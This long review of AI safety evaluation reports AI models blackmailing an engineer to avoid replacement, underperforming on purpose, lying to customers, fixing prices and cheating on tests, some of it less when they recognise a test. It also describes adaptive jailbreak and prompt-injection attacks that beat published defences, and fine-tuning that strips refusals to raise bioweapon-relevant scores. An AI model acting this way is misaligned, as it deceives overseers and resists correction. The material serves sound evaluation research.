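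The main evaluation produces an *effort curve* for each tester, which shows how many requests the tester had fulfilled after each amount of time. The developer combines these curves and extends them to longer times. To convert effort into risk, it estimates the expected harm per year as

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage if one succeeds, *f(t)* the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

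The effort curve enters through *p(t)*. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day and must spend an extra time *E(r)* on getting past the safeguards to have *r* requests answered, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In words, the same *r* answers give the novice the same chance of success, but the novice gets them *E(r)* later.

Suppose 20 novices make an attempt each year. Each needs 90 answers, can use three a day, and has a 10% chance of success after getting them all. With an unguarded assistant this takes 30 days, and 40% of novices persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.8 a year. Suppose the effort curve shows that getting past the safeguards 90 times takes another 60 days. Only 5% of novices persist for 90 days, so the expected number falls to 0.1 a year. If the expected number without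 any assistant is 0.04, the safeguards cut the assistant's contribution from 0.76 to 0.06 successes a year.

In this example, the safeguards remain possible to beat. They work because most novices give up, and experts have to guess how many would. If 20% of novices persisted for 90 days instead of 5%, the assistant would add 0.36 successes a year, six times as many, and the red team's results would be the same.

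### Which claims make the estimate conservative

The developer's argument depends on six claims, each meant to keep it from understating the risk. The last column of the table gives a way each claim could be wrong.

| Claim | Support for it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The requests represent what a novice would ask | Experts choose them, and testers may start with the easiest | An easier way to cause harm that the experts overlooked |
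| The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the released ones | Apart from bans, the only difference is how often the developer patches weaknesses | Novices who benefit from many answers in one day |
| Testers are abler on average than novices, as well resourced and well motivated | Hiring standards, bonuses and a ban on shareholding | One lucky or gifted outsider among many |
| The time added for bans is not too long | A separate red team and expert adjustment | A cheap supply of stolen accounts |
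| The risk model errs towards too much risk | Experts choose cautious values | Novices who persist longer than expected |
| The developer can respond in time if the safeguards suddenly fail | Simulation of the worst case | Harm that takes days instead of months |

The second claim looks the weakest, because the tested system is better defended than the released one. In deployment the developer would patch newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, but in the test it does so every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first. Clymer and his co-authors argue that a tester who found a universal jailbreak could otherwise work through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, whereas a novice could use only three answers before the next day's patch. They call the change conservative, which is true only if a novice can't benefit from a fourth answer that day.

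The claim about testers' ability compares an average tester with an average novice. As with the fifty testers and the million users, this comparison provides little evidence about whether anyone in a large population will find a jailbreak and publish it. Under the safety case, the red team addresses that possibility by continuing to search for jailbreaks after release, watching the internet and black markets for new methods, and repeating the estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

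To check that a month is short enough, the developer simulates a universal jailbreak that appears without warning and can't be fixed. In the published example, which uses illustrative inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attempts take a long time and those already under way must first start to benefit from the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not suit a threat that a person could carry out in a few days, or with only a few answers from the model.

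They also warn that evaluations can be too conservative and "cry wolf". If a developer cautiously doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage per success, the proportion of novices who persist and their chance of success, these multiply to make the calculated risk 16 times its best guess. The developer might then withhold a system that is well within the limit. Each of the four choices could seem reasonable by itself, so the developer should report its best guess as well as the cautious figure.

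### What a fixed set of attacks misses

Researchers have often tested their new defences much more mildly, using a published list of attacks or an automated attack designed for something else. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with new attacks. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

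Some of the 12 defences added instructions that reminded the model of its real task, and others trained the model on examples of attacks. Others filtered the text going in or out. The rest, including MELON, relied on a hidden check that attackers weren't supposed to know about. The researchers chose an attack suited to each defence, but all the attacks followed the same loop, in which a person or program proposes an attack, sees how well it works, and uses the result to improve the next one. In one version, a language model wrote the variations and another scored them. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had beaten the defences and not just fooled the automatic grader.

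Training on known attacks gave little protection against new ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had let through 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections, but the adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, another defence of this type, failed every time.

The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, show most clearly why the original tests were uninformative. The table gives the percentage of prompt injections that succeeded, first with one standard attack and then with an adaptive search limited to 800 queries per case.

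| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Standard attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% |

The standard attack failed against every defence, but it also failed when there was no defence at all. In the terms of the likelihood ratio, a useless defence was certain to pass, so a pass was no evidence that a defence worked. Someone who tested only the defended model would have seen a perfect score and credited the defence with it. (The figure for Protect AI comes from a slightly different set of tasks, so it doesn't show that the filter made matters worse.)

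When the search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries to reach the first success, depending on the model and the defence. It didn't need the unlimited resources that Nasr and his co-authors allow an attacker in principle. Most of these defences would have failed against an attacker with ordinary resources who was willing to adapt.

More than 500 people competed in the contest, for prizes of up to $8,000. The organisers disguised the models' names and didn't tell participants that there might be defences. Even so, at least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 combinations that the researchers used to compare people with the automated search. The search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the search had only one run at it.

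Success rates per submission were much lower. Against MELON they ranged from 0% to 2.4%, depending on the model, under a stricter rule that also required the assistant to finish the user's own task. A developer could accurately report that fewer than one attack in forty had worked, even though somebody in the contest got through every time the researchers looked at the results as a whole. The rate per submission depends on how many beginners take part and how often they repeat themselves, so it reflects the mix of contestants more than the strength of the defence.

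Some defences did better than the headline result. When PIGuard protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search's success rate was 71%, though the proportion of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed fell from 74% to 39%. The researchers also left out defences that make the assistant fix its plan before it reads any untrusted material. In most of their test cases, the attack would certainly have failed against these defences, because the hidden instructions would have arrived too late to change the plan. Such defences suit only some tasks, but the study's finding that 12 particular defences were weak does not show that every possible defence is.

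### The case for realistic attackers

Wang and colleagues, at the data and testing company Scale AI, think that red-teaming research no longer reflects what attackers do. A developer can ban users and patch its system, so an attack that needs thousands of undisguised queries might never work in practice. They argue that researchers should assume attackers can make only a limited number of queries, and should test complete products, including the tools and monitoring around the model. They would also prioritize long conversations over single messages, since models that resist a single hostile message often comply after several.

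Extra access can also make the red team unlike any real attacker. Someone who has stolen a model can usually remove its safeguards with a little more training. A test that gives attackers the whole model but forbids them to train it therefore doesn't represent a thief, who could train it, or a customer, who wouldn't have the whole model. Wang and colleagues concede that developers might still find such a test useful for making a model especially robust before offering it as an online service.

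Their main concern is that few people work on AI safety, and defending against impossible attackers takes time away from defending against likely ones. They cite image recognition as a warning. Researchers in that field spent more than ten years trying to protect classifiers against attackers who could change each pixel only slightly. The problem is still unsolved, and real attackers have no reason to obey that limit.

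In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. The limit on pixel changes was artificial, but everyone used it, so researchers could compare defences and see whether they were making progress. Attackers of language models may type anything, and some may also retrain the model. Without an agreed limit on the attacker, it is hard to tell which defence is better.

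### Ranking defences and certifying one

Both objections are valid against some uses of a harsher test. Someone who wants to rank defences needs the same attacker for all of them, with a limit tight enough that they don't all fail. On GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack had a 0% success rate against every defence, while the search with 800 queries had rates from 47% to 81%. Nasr and his co-authors expect that a larger budget would raise the rates for this model, and a large enough one might bring them all close to 100%, making the defences hard to distinguish again. They warn readers not to use their figures for ranking, because they tested defences on different tasks. The order also depends on the model. Spotlighting had the lowest rate on GPT-5 Mini, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro it let through 99% of attacks.

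A developer who wants to *certify* a system, by showing that its failure rate is below some limit, needs to test it against an attacker at least as strong as the strongest one in the threat model. Suppose the developer expects serious attackers to spend between 20 and 200 hours. A 60-hour test would be realistic, and a sensible basis for comparing two products. But a system that survives 60 hours could fail at 100, so the certifying test should allow at least 200. If the red team then breaks in after 2,000 hours, the developer has learned something useful, but the system hasn't failed the test.

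This also limits how far the developer should follow Nasr and his co-authors, who ask whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographer's sense if a rented cluster of computers can defeat it in a day. That is a fair standard for a defence that anyone can attack in private for as long as they like. A safeguard that takes months to beat may be good enough against a novice with less than $30,000 and an account that the developer can close, but a red team with no limits would report only that the safeguard had failed.

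Much of what Wang and colleagues ask for is compatible with a harsher test. The red team should have the real product, with its tools, memory and long conversations, but more hours, money, skill and knowledge than real attackers have. Even bans, their main example of a real defence that researchers ignore, can count in a harsher test if the developer converts them into time lost by the attacker, as Clymer and colleagues do.

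An effort curve can be used both to rank safeguards and to certify them, provided that the same red team tests every system under the same rules. If the team needs 40 hours to beat one safeguard and 400 to beat another, the second ranks higher. To certify either one, the developer must also specify how long it expects attackers to try. If that limit is 200 hours, only the second safeguard would pass, and a single campaign by one team would be weak evidence even for that.

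## Testing dangerous capabilities at their strongest

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of *open-weight* models. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, then run the models privately and train them further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model scored about zero on long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

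The zero was therefore no evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. A red team attacking a safeguard can assume that the model would be dangerous without it, but a developer also needs to know how dangerous. The developer may hope to show that the model doesn't need safeguards, or may know that anyone could remove them, as with open weights.

A test score is only a lower limit on what a model can do, since better instructions or tools might have raised it. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper limit on what people could do with it. By the bounding argument, strong elicitation can provide that limit if testers get at least as much out of the model as anyone who might misuse it. "Deployment" here includes anything people later do to the model.

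*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives two more reasons for strong elicitation. Someone may discover a better technique after release, when it is too late to add safeguards that the developer thought unnecessary. The paper cites Glazunov and Brand, who in 2024 raised scores on a computer-security benchmark up to 20-fold using tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Strong elicitation also helps check that nobody has adjusted a model to fail its tests while keeping the ability.

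### Ways to raise a score

Testing a helpful-only model keeps testers from mistaking refusal for inability. OpenAI cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its scores on general benchmarks. This test condition is realistic for an open-weight model, because people have already published "uncensored" versions of many others.

Testers may give a model tools, such as web search or the ability to run commands on a computer, for tasks it can't complete by writing text alone. They also write *scaffolding*, the software that connects the model to its tools and lets it work through many steps. They can also use more computation on each task by letting the model reason for longer, taking the most common of several answers, or counting the task as completed if any one of several attempts succeeds.

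Further training is the most invasive way to bring out a model's capabilities because it changes the model itself. It usually requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. If attackers could get either, a test without further training may not be harsher than deployment.

Developers sometimes leave out even the simple steps. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

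### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call *malicious fine-tuning*. They tested this version but never released it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* in biology if it would give novices meaningful help they couldn't get elsewhere in making known biological threats. The researchers studied biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to High there and they didn't expect a little more training to change that.

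The researchers imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It could retrain gpt-oss extensively but lacked the expertise and computing power to build an equally capable model from scratch. The researchers played this adversary themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods.

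Cost does not clearly separate retraining a model from building one from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The adversary must therefore lack mainly expertise, along with money for the experiments that precede a successful run.

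This adversary is also far more skilled than the novice in the definition of High. That makes the test harsher but still reasonable, because a skilled group could retrain the model once and publish it for novices to download.

The study compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both domains, and with three rival open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows the retrained model's results, as reported in the study and the model card.

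| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on making a biological weapon | Lower | About equal | Higher |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the experts' consensus |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert |
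| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Higher than all three | Below the 80th-percentile expert |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared | No human results |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared | No human results |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further biology tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

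The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The hacking challenges were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. Retraining raised the score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Web searches helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

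The researchers also estimated what persistence would achieve. If the model succeeds on a single attempt with probability *p*, they model the share of challenges it solves within *k* attempts as

$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 5% chance per attempt needs 27 attempts to solve three quarters of the challenges. If α is 0.5, it needs about 730. From the gpt-oss results, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws on private computers could afford that many. An intruder in a live network would risk discovery.

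OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either domain. The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release.

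### What the comparisons support

OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, and it tested most of them without web browsing, although it used jailbreaks to get past their refusals. This unequal treatment makes the test of whether gpt-oss advanced the state of the art more cautious, because the same training would presumably have raised the rivals' scores and reduced any lead gpt-oss had. A rival that was harder to retrain might have gained little, however, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare how easily each model could be fine-tuned.

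Testing rival open models without the same training doesn't reliably show how dangerous open models already were. If that training would have raised Kimi K2's scores above o3's, the public already had access to a more dangerous model than the published scores suggest, whether or not OpenAI released gpt-oss.

The answer also depended on when the models were compared. SecureBio used DeepSeek R1 as its main comparison because it was then the strongest open model, and found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and in OpenAI's own tests both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. If each developer asks only whether its model is far ahead of the best existing one, ten releases could add two points each, 20 in total, without any one counting as a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering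 absolute risk as well.

The paper's case on absolute risk relies heavily on the retrained gpt-oss being generally weaker than o3, which is below OpenAI's High capability threshold. But the paper doesn't report how far below the threshold o3 was. In biology the gap may have been small, because OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less useful to a criminal. The comparison with human experts is more direct evidence. A novice would need help finding what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, and gpt-oss was worse at this than experts, even after extra training aimed at this weakness.

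The hardest gap to close is between what attackers could do in 2025 and what they will be able to do in later years. OpenAI can't recall the weights or add safeguards to downloaded copies, so attackers can apply any training method discovered later to the same model. The researchers list several things a later attacker might add, including better data, more elaborate scaffolding, and the documents about dangerous biology that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

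OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini. With refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology tests, so restoring the missing material might add little. A similar comparison was impossible for methods that had not yet been invented.

### Acting before the threshold

Developers can allow for later gains with a *safety buffer*, strengthening a model's safeguards when it comes within a set distance of the dangerous level. The buffer also covers the time between tests, because developers can't test continuously.

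Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80% on some test, and scores are rising by 5 points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs two months to prepare new safeguards. A model could gain 25 points in the five months between one test and the completion of safeguards prompted by the next, so the developer should start preparing them when a model scores 55%. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, a model that scored 54% will reach 84% by the next test, and the developer will learn that the 25-point buffer was too small only after the model has become dangerous.

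A buffer measured in months works only if the developer can add safeguards later. A developer releasing open weights has to leave enough room beforehand for every improvement people might make over the life of the model. Wallace and colleagues don't set such a buffer for gpt-oss, relying instead on the strength of their retraining and on o3 being below High.

Developers can also measure buffers in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. Tripling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency increases effective compute ninefold. If a developer retests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 for other improvements, such as better prompts and tools. A new prompting technique equivalent to doubling effective compute would exceed that margin.

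### What the current frameworks require

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, set a sixfold buffer and allotted 1% of compute to elicitation. The company dropped both figures in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), such specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer was needed. Anthropic also admitted at the time that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. The revised policy required testers to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results.

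The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 does not set a standard for elicitation or a buffer. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with evidence about its models' abilities, the threats it has considered, its safeguards and its view of the remaining risk. It promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk. That could include elicitation as strong as before, but outsiders can no longer compare the effort with a published minimum.

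Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an *alert threshold* as a buffer before each level of ability that could lead to severe harm. The threshold is designed to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Testers try to use suitable scaffolding, extra computation and other enhancements so that they assess both the model alone and the systems people are likely to build with it. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

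When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and plans a response. If it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from that level, it may update the alert threshold. This avoids repeated false alarms, but it also makes the buffer between the threshold and the dangerous level depend on the company's judgement just when a stricter reading would be most inconvenient.

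OpenAI combined test scores with expert review when it assessed gpt-oss. It compares a model's scores with "indicative thresholds", which suggest that the model may have reached High capability, and its Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence. For open-weight models, OpenAI says that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways in which a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists capability elicitation as a feature of seven companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies differ in how precisely they define it.

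### When a developer can't rule out a capability

A test can end without showing whether a model has reached a dangerous level, so the developer needs a default for inconclusive results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version since replaced, required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company would then strengthen the safeguards and test for the next threshold up. A developer following this rule will catch more dangerous models, but it will also put unnecessary safeguards on some harmless ones.

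Wallace and colleagues similarly write that ChatGPT Agent "has been treated as" High in biology, which is weaker than saying it had reached High.

The default becomes more important as models improve. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The company therefore did some of the work required for a model past the threshold, which includes a similar argument about the risks from models with harmful goals of their own.

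Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version doesn't contain the old default. The company must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. It also recommends that developers in general make a strong argument for safety once their models cross one.

Taking precautions is much easier when a developer hosts the model itself. OpenAI could treat ChatGPT Agent as High and still offer it with stronger safeguards. If the company had treated gpt-oss as High, it could have added refusals and filters, but anyone with the weights could have removed them. The only reliable precaution would have been not to release the weights. A developer that wants to release weights therefore has more reason to interpret an uncertain result in its own favour, even though mistakes are hardest to undo once the weights are public.

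### How much elicitation is enough

There is always some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so testers have no natural stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* aims for roughly the effort that a motivated attacker would make. It calls exceeding that effort, as a harsher test would, "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety", but leaves the right amount of effort as an open question.

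Testers who only try to match attackers' effort have to guess how hard attackers will try, and their tests will fall short if the guess is too low. Google DeepMind says in its framework that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into assessing the risk, so evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to work significantly harder at that than it does. For that capability, its own experience of how much its models speed up its research can serve as evidence.

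The two documents are compatible if testers work about as hard as an attacker would, then set a threshold that leaves a margin for attackers who do better. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, suggests conservative thresholds for cases where a state has better data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software flaws.

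A margin is a good substitute for further effort only if the developer can predict how much that effort would raise scores. Evidence so far suggests that the gains vary widely. When OpenAI tried three additional methods to improve gpt-oss's hacking performance, none added more than four percentage points, probably because the model had already been trained extensively to use tools. Glazunov and Brand raised scores on another security benchmark up to 20-fold. A five-point margin would have covered the gains in the first case but been almost useless in the second.

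More elicitation takes testers' time and may lead the developer to withhold a model that is safe enough. Testers can reduce these problems by recording the score at each level of effort, first with refusals removed, then with tools, and then with increasingly expensive training. If a model scores 40%, 60% and 61% at those three levels, further effort of the same kinds probably won't add much. If the last score were 75%, the testers would have good reason to continue, and they could also say how much an attacker would have to spend to reach that score.

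Testers have the most reason to exceed an attacker's likely effort when a model's weights will be openly released. A company that hosts a model can retest it when someone publishes a better technique, and then tighten its safeguards. It can't do that for weights others have already downloaded, so testers should measure their effort against the best that anyone will do with those weights for as long as they are useful.

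A developer has to say what resources it expects attackers to have, whatever standard it chooses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they use those resources to justify their elicitation effort. It gives 75% on this criterion to a framework that names several techniques and ties the effort to attackers' resources, but marks it down for not specifying those resources or how much computing power testers would use for fine-tuning. OpenAI's seven-figure budget for gpt-oss is more specific, though it could mean anything from $1 million to nearly $10 million.

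Outsiders also need to see what the testers did. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends that developers document their elicitation and submit it for independent review, along with transcripts of individual runs. For gpt-oss, OpenAI showed a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked highly urgent. It added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and a new test whose answers were not online. It declined a recommendation to apply stronger scaffolding to every test, because it had tried this on some of them and expected limited gains from the rest.

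## Testing a model's conduct under stronger temptation

A model that can do something harmful may never do it unless someone asks. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes *capability*, the ability to perform an act, from *propensity*, the tendency to attempt it. Strong elicitation measures capability, and temptation scenarios measure propensity.

To tempt a model, testers may set its assigned goal against its developer's wishes, tell it that a newer system will replace it, or make a rule easy to break. OpenAI describes several such scenarios in a March 2026 post about its o3 model. In one, the model keeps a log in which some readings exceed a required limit, and honest entries will bring penalties. In another, the model gets an impossible programming job, and the testers check whether it claims to have finished. In a third, it learns that a high score on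 a set of questions will have an unwelcome result, such as losing some of its abilities, and the testers check whether it answers wrongly on purpose.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes it as a series of stress tests in simulated companies, in which the model controlled an email account. The central scenario first appeared in the system card for Claude 4, the safety report Anthropic published with that model. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the card's description of the scenario, in which emails imply that the company will soon replace the model with a new one and that the engineer responsible is having an extramarital affair. The model failed if it tried to make the engineer call off the replacement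 by threatening to reveal the affair.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In its main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test before acting. The model blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the restraint, because the runs were grouped by what the model concluded, and something else that varied between them could have affected both its conclusion and its behaviour. But the eightfold difference makes any rate from such a scenario hard to interpret.

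### Newer models

Later tests use other scenarios, so their results don't show whether blackmail has become rarer. Some apply much gentler pressure. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to make as much money as it can. According to *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a February 2026 newsletter article, Claude Opus 4.6 earned significantly more than earlier models, partly by lying to people and fixing prices. It promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then debated whether to pay it because "every dollar counts". The model could have made money honestly throughout, so the scenario's design explains less of this misconduct than of the blackmail.

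*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), tests Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, on a set of *honeypots*, tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also exploited scoring flaws in a programming task that nobody had built as a honeypot. The post tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the big improvement is limited to particular situations it can tell apart.

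To check whether recognition was responsible, peralice took a honeypot on which the model often cheated and added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This is better evidence of cause and effect than Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4's runs, because the experimenter decided which runs got the line, but it comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment.

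The 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat when it believed the situation was real, since it may have recognised some of those runs as tests even without the added line. If it recognised half of them and cheated in 7% of that half, it must have cheated in 61% of the rest.

### How a stronger temptation can make a test easier

The more dramatic the temptation, the more likely a model may be to recognise a test. If it then behaves better, it breaks the fourth premise of the bounding argument, that being tested doesn't improve the system's behaviour. Let *r* be the share of test runs that the model recognises, *g* its rate of misconduct in those runs and *h* its rate in the others. The rate that the testers record is then

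$$p_{\text{test}} = r\,g + (1-r)\,h$$

Suppose a deployed model breaks a rule 2% of the time when doing so would help it, but only 0.1% of the time when it recognises that it is being tested. The testers write three versions of a scene, each more tempting than the last.

| Version | Runs recognised as a test | Misconduct in the other runs | Misconduct recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 3% | 2.4% |
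| Strong | 60% | 10% | 4.1% |
| Lurid | 99.5% | 40% | 0.3% |

The lurid version contains the strongest temptation but produces the lowest rate of misconduct. Its acceleration factor is 0.15, so by definition it is milder than deployment. A developer who ran it 300 times would have a 41% chance of seeing no misconduct. If they saw none, they would report an upper limit of 1%, which is half the true rate in deployment. That limit is valid for the test, but it doesn't carry over to a situation that the model takes to be real.

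Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's conduct. OpenAI points out that a model may correctly identify a test but wrongly conclude that the testers want it to follow any instructions it is given. In the scenario with the unwelcome high score, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about grading and oversight rose from 23.5% at a late stage of its capability training to 54.5% at release. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period. If recognition makes a model behave worse, the test overstates the risk, and the bounding argument still holds. The developer therefore needs to know whether recognition improves or worsens conduct, by how much, and how often the model recognises a test.

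### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to ask the model, as Needham and colleagues (2025) did when they showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. Summerfield and colleagues report that the models were good at telling evaluations from ordinary chats, but object to calling this knowledge of being tested. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without having any information about whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

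*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained simple detectors on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that the detectors could separate test prompts from real ones. The model's internal activity therefore contains information that distinguishes the two, but this doesn't establish that the information affects what the model does.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. First, they had a separate copy of the model classify each transcript as a test or real use. Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend). Third, they searched for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model. "Replayed traffic"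 in the table means real conversations for which GPT-5.2 wrote a new final reply.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
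| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The three measures differ widely on the same tests. When asked directly, the model identified practically every traditional test, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It mentioned an alignment test much less often in its own reasoning. The first column is an upper estimate of *r*, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so while working. The second is closer to a lower estimate, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

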